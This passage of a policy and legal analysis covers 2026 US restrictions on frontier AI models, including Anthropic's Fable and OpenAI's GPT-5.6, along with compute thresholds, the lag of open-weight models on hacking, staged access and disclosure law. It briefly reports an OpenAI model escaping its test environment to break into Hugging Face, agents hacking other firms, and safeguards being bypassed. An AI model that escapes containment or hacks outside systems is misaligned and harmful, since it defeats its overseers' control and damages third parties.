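In return, Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and offered the government earlier access to future models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter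 set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the order, but its lawyers quote the reservation directly.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the order against Anthropic. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners because it had "Mythos-like" capability.

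OpenAI complied on June 26. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported more bluntly that the government had to clear customers first. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that only about 20 organisations got access. OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

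On July 7, after more government testing, a source told Axios that OpenAI had a green light for a public launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. But OpenAI itself said it had received a green light, according to Fortune (2026), and it released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. The official may have been right that no law required permission, but OpenAI waited until it had some before releasing the model.

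### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework around August 1 and described it to a few companies on August 4. It told them it would not publish the text.

Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During a 30-day review, developers would restrict their own employees' access to the model and log who used it. Open models are exempt, which is odd if the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, because nobody can switch off a model that people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours.

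Axios reported that by September companies still had questions about whom to contact, who would review their models and which models counted. One person summed up the definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model, much as Justice Potter Stewart said he knew hard-core pornography when he saw it.

The government has reasons to keep part of the framework secret. A published threshold for hacking ability could help a developer train a model to fall just below it, and would show foreign governments what American officials consider dangerous. Those reasons don't apply to how long the review takes, who conducts it or how a company can object. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) also reports a worry that firms nobody briefed may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

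More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the administration to release information about the framework, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It also wanted the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

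On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31. It cited three exemptions for the framework, including one for classified information, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). That exemption is hard to reconcile with what a White House official said in August when defending the decision not to publish the framework: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to ..." (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The government may have classified the document later, or classified only part of it.

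The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials have delayed other models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on September 1 and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) mentions no government hold, but the public wouldn't know about a review before release unless the company disclosed it. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that new models were already going through the review process that month.

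### Security or retaliation?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, defended the June 12 order as a last resort. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

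Anthropic's description of its models partly supports this. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards separate Fable from Mythos. A weakness in those safeguards was worth worrying about even if the first thing it allowed was minor.

Anthropic replied that it was indeed minor. It reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. These tests deserve some caution because the company wanted its product back. But it also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that good, the case for taking Fable away from everyone looks weak in hindsight. The officials who acted on June 12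 did not have two weeks of joint testing to rely on, but that justifies a pause of a few days better than one with no end date.

Critics suspected that the government issued the export order because of a grudge against Anthropic. Since February the Defense Department had been trying to label the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic was fighting this in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he was right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models.

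The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes retaliation less likely to be the whole explanation, since the administration also restricted a company it had no such quarrel with. However, the administration negotiated with OpenAI, while it gave Anthropic an order. Sacks's claim that Anthropic had first refused a request would explain the difference. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick when officials first raised their concerns, whether they asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, and whether other public models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

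Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau behind the letter, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own risk assessments. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The public evidence is not enough to determine what motivated the order. If the government had been required to prove the danger to a judge, its motive would have mattered less.

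### Compared with a film censor

Under *Freedman*, censors could hold back a film only briefly, and only if they went to court and proved their case. Neither of the June restrictions came close to meeting this standard, and the August framework is hard to assess without its text.

| | Order against Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a public standard? | No | No | No |
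| Is there a deadline? | No | No | Reportedly 30 days |
| Must the government go to court? | No | No | Unknown |
| Who has to make the case? | Anthropic, to get a licence | In practice, OpenAI | Unknown |

Lutnick could have kept the controls for a year without explaining himself to a judge. The Constitution requires *Freedman*'s safeguards only if models are speech, but they are good protection against arbitrary decisions in any licensing system. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

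The framework's deadline matters little if a company can't safely ignore the review. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. Under *Bantam Books*, that remark would help a company argue that its cooperation was not voluntary.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects to a president having sole control over the release of new models. It says that under secret rules, a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. It adds that an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude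 the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that either happened. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports Kessler's more hopeful view that the controls were a step towards objective standards for the whole industry.

The US government did require a licence for Fable and Mythos, although the licence was for access by foreigners and the requirement began after release. GPT-5.6 did not legally need a licence, but OpenAI acted as if it did.

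### The lawsuit that ended early

Anthropic did not sue over the export order, but its customer Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, did. On June 23, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on whether using a chatbot counts as an export.

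Anthropic was evidently willing to litigate, since it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's label. But negotiation restored its product in less than three weeks, and even a quick lawsuit could have taken longer. The export control statute also exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, which leaves a company with narrower arguments. And a company that wins in court still has to deal with the same officials when it releases its next model. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because it received only a request.

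### What users lost

The public had access to Fable 5 for just over three days, then lost it for almost 19. GPT-5.6 launched publicly 13 days after its preview. Older models from both companies stayed available, so most people could use a slightly worse model instead. Legion claimed that each day without Fable disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*.

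The order was about hacking, but people who used Fable to write love stories or revise for exams also lost access. A use-based rule would not have affected them. Anthropic could have kept the model available to Americans only by checking every user's nationality, presumably with identity documents. That would have raised the same privacy problems as age checks, and foreigners would still have had no access.

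Users were still monitored even though the regulation targeted the model. Anthropic had required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable since its launch to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. The filter Anthropic added to restore access to the model also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable passes those requests to an older model. Anthropic has promised to reduce these errors but has not given a date.

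## Do capability rules pick out dangerous models, and how long do they hold?

The Commerce Department could name Fable and Mythos in a letter, but a general law has to describe the models it covers. Legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that went into training and the developer's revenue. These criteria easily identify the largest developers but miss some smaller models with dangerous skills. Even a rule that covers the right model works only for a while, because models that anyone can download tend to catch up within about two to seven months.

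### Compute, money or tests

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Engineers estimate it from the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and the number of tokens in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, and correcting the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about an eighth of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

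A developer can work out how much computing power a model's training will use before it starts, and an inspector can check the answer against the company's chips and electricity bills. They don't have to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

**Revenue or spending** is even easier to check, and exempting developers below a minimum spares universities and startups that can't afford a compliance department. Entity-based regulation relies on this measure alone, but a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model safer.

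**Tests** come closest to measuring what legislators worry about, such as whether a model can break into a company's network. President Trump's June order used a classified test of hacking ability. But somebody has to choose the tests, set the score that counts as dangerous and keep both up to date.

| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
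| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and keep ownership details on file with the state | Takes effect in January 2027 |
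| Great American AI Act draft | 10²⁶ FLOP and $50 million in revenue, with further duties above $500 million | Similar to California, plus a licensed audit every six months | Draft only |
| Anthropic's June proposal | 10²⁵ FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Test the model, publish results, hire an independent evaluator, secure the weights | Proposal only |

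The drafters in Congress expected their definitions to become outdated. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commerce Department's testing centre would have advised every year from 2028 on whether to update them, and California has a similar provision.

The penalties differ more than the duties. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation and New York's is $3 million for a repeat violation. Quartz reports that Anthropic also favors tying penalties to global revenue and raising them for repeated violations.

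### The EU's first cases

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 employees when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

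*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the office was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), agents from both companies had hacked other firms, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers this. In one case, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The Act's duties mostly concern models that companies place on the European market, so they are hard to apply to a model still in testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning both companies in late November.

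A rule that applies only once a model is released would have come too late for Hugging Face. The American state laws and the federal draft partly address this problem by requiring large developers to plan for and report on catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, shows how much a model's abilities can change without a new base model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier. Yet its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, it rose from 77.2 to 84.5, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists these scores, which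 Z.ai reported itself.

The improvement came from further training, which California's law counts towards a model's total compute. But if that training added, say, a tenth to the total, both versions would almost certainly fall on the same side of a threshold, even though the newer one is far better at writing attacks.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, makes the FLOP count even less informative. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 percent of the EU's threshold. That figure leaves out the computation that trained the stronger model. The small model will probably have less knowledge of most subjects than the stronger one, but that may not matter to someone who wants help with one kind of attack.

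Users can also make a model more capable by letting it work for longer. On ExploitGym, another test of how well models write attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 105 with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit, with the same weights and training compute. A regulator who classified the model by its training would not know how long users would later let it run.

### Choosing whom to examine

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds only select models for a closer look, much as a tax office audits large companies more often without assuming that they cheat. The EU's law works roughly this way: the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose the risks in question, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it.

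The reply is convincing for large, harmless models, because their developers lose some time and money and the public loses little. It is weaker for small, dangerous models, because somebody has to notice them first, and a 36-person unit cannot test every model that appears on Hugging Face. A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find the companies likely to reach a new ability first, but it works poorly for finding everyone who has that ability a year later.

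Direct tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on hacking tasks and in simulated company networks. AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its setup to get the best out of them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model also refused some tasks until the testers asked again, so a less persistent tester would have recorded a failure.

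A model's risk also depends on the software around it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model by itself "materially understates the risk", because attackers give it tools and let it act on its own. The point is sound, though Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and so benefits from alarm.

Some tests make models look more capable than they are. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack. Public benchmarks may also overstate a model's capability, because its developer can tune it to tests that anyone can see.

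If an attack succeeds in a realistic test, a regulator should therefore conclude that the model has the ability. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the tester may have given up too soon.

### How long before anyone can download it?

A capability rule can stop a developer from releasing a model to everyone, but other developers can still catch up. The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long a restriction would stay effective.

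Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of model ability to find when a closed model on public sale had first matched each open one. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

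The gap seems to be longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had put GLM-5.2's lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

The order varies between sets of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Commerce Department's testing centre, matched that model's general ability to a closed model six months older and its hacking ability to one four months older. Developers' choices also affect the gap. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it. A three-month lag on a general index therefore doesn't mean that a dangerous skill will spread in three months.

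All these figures measure the lag from the day a closed model became available. Raschka points out that companies may have had equally good private models before then. Keeping a model private might also lengthen the lag, because competitors couldn't train on its answers.

### What defenders can do with the time

Suppose that on January 1 a developer finishes a model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, and the law lets only vetted defenders use it. The defenders immediately find 200 serious flaws, and the software makers fix ten a week.

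| Lag | An open model catches up | Flaws fixed by then | Time left to install the last fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days | April 4 | About 130 | None, with about 70 flaws still open |
| Six months | July 1 | All 200 | About six weeks |
| Seven months | August 1 | All 200 | About ten weeks |

The numbers of flaws and fixes are invented, but they illustrate why a few extra months matter. With the shorter lag, attackers get the tool while a third of the flaws are still open. With the longer lag, the outcome depends on whether the hospitals' technicians have installed the fixes.

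In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after announcing the model, the company said that comparable ones had arrived. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

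In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had made the debate about restricting Mythos pointless. He was right that the restriction couldn't last. But defenders still benefit from finding 10,000 flaws before attackers have a similar tool, if they fix those flaws.

Publishing a fix can help an attacker. Firefox's developers work in public, so a fix can appear in the browser's code before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers therefore need to shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it, and they need people to do the work. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recounts that emergency response teams were under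 strain after a wave of serious flaws that became known as "Black October", though he thought the rush to repair things looked like the system working.

Most people would have to rent a server to run a powerful open model. KIberblick gives 217 GB of memory as the minimum for GLM-5.3, far more than an ordinary laptop has. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of using a model at a given level of performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. This makes each attack cheaper once a capable model is available, but it doesn't show that training such a model has become cheaper at the same rate, so it isn't a sound basis for predicting when a new developer will cross a threshold.

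Biological misuse is harder to prepare for than hacking. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking tasks, and it refused none of the risky ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A software maker can send a fix to a million computers overnight, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, even though their makers knew which virus they were fighting. A lag of three to seven months is enough to tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders or stock up on masks, but probably not to prepare a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

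### Registered users only

Under **staged access**, a developer first gives a model to a small group of vetted users, watches what they do, and admits more people as safeguards improve or defenders finish their repairs. It can also release the model to the public with some abilities blocked, then unblock those abilities for people who prove who they are and why they need them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai instead held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, then released the weights to everyone. Two weeks gives the partners time to find some problems, but gives everyone else little time to fix their software. After the release, Z.ai could no longer monitor users or cut off their access.

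The limited public evidence suggests that large institutions get access first. In June, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations, and the Commerce Department at first restored access to Mythos 5 only for approved American ones. A hospital in Canada runs much of the same software as one in Ohio, and so do many small clinics that developers are unlikely to invite.

Registration by organisation is especially awkward for open-source software, because volunteers maintain much of it. A volunteer may maintain a program that banks depend on but have no employer to vouch for the work. A fair scheme would let volunteers qualify through the projects they maintain, give reasons for any refusal and let them appeal.

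In biology, a developer could limit detailed help with dangerous viruses to researchers at laboratories that already have safety committees and government inspections. This would serve most professionals well but exclude a student working alone. It also wouldn't stop every attacker, because an insider could pass almost any identity check. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

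Staged access also reduces users' privacy somewhat, because the developer can link their names to questions about hacking or diseases. This is easier to justify if users must identify themselves only for a few narrow abilities than if they must register to use the model at all. The burden also tends to shrink with time, because the volunteers and students whom the developer turned away can eventually use the same open models that attackers do. If a government kept the checks after that point, it would be monitoring law-abiding users but missing attackers, who would be using a downloaded copy.

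### Can the state make developers explain themselves?

The First Amendment also limits laws that make companies publish information, because those laws compel speech. In the leading case, xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to post high-level summaries of their training data.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts apply to disclosure laws. Strict scrutiny is the starting point when the state dictates what someone must say. If the law regulates commercial speech, such as advertising, courts apply *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny. The most lenient standard, *Zauderer*, allows the state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.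 Most disclosure laws survive under *Zauderer*.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products. But he applied *Central Hudson*, since the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising. He said it was too early to decide whether California was asking for more than it needed, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) presents a free speech group's argument that such laws help the public make informed decisions.

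SB 53 may be more vulnerable than AB 2013 because assessing the risk of a catastrophe requires a developer to give an opinion, while the size of a dataset is a fact. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required businesses "to opine on" harmful content. Those reports went to the state on request and not to the public, so making AI safety reports confidential may not solve the problem.

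Legislators can reduce the risk by requiring a developer to publish facts, such as which tests it ran, how long it let the model work, which tools it provided and what score the model got. Readers could then judge the danger for themselves. Publishing the test conditions would also help them interpret a low score, which means little without those details. But publishing a full account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it, so some results would have to go only to the government.

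The burden on free expression here falls mainly on companies, not users. Developers have to describe their products, and a hostile official could use vague questions to punish a developer with unpopular views.
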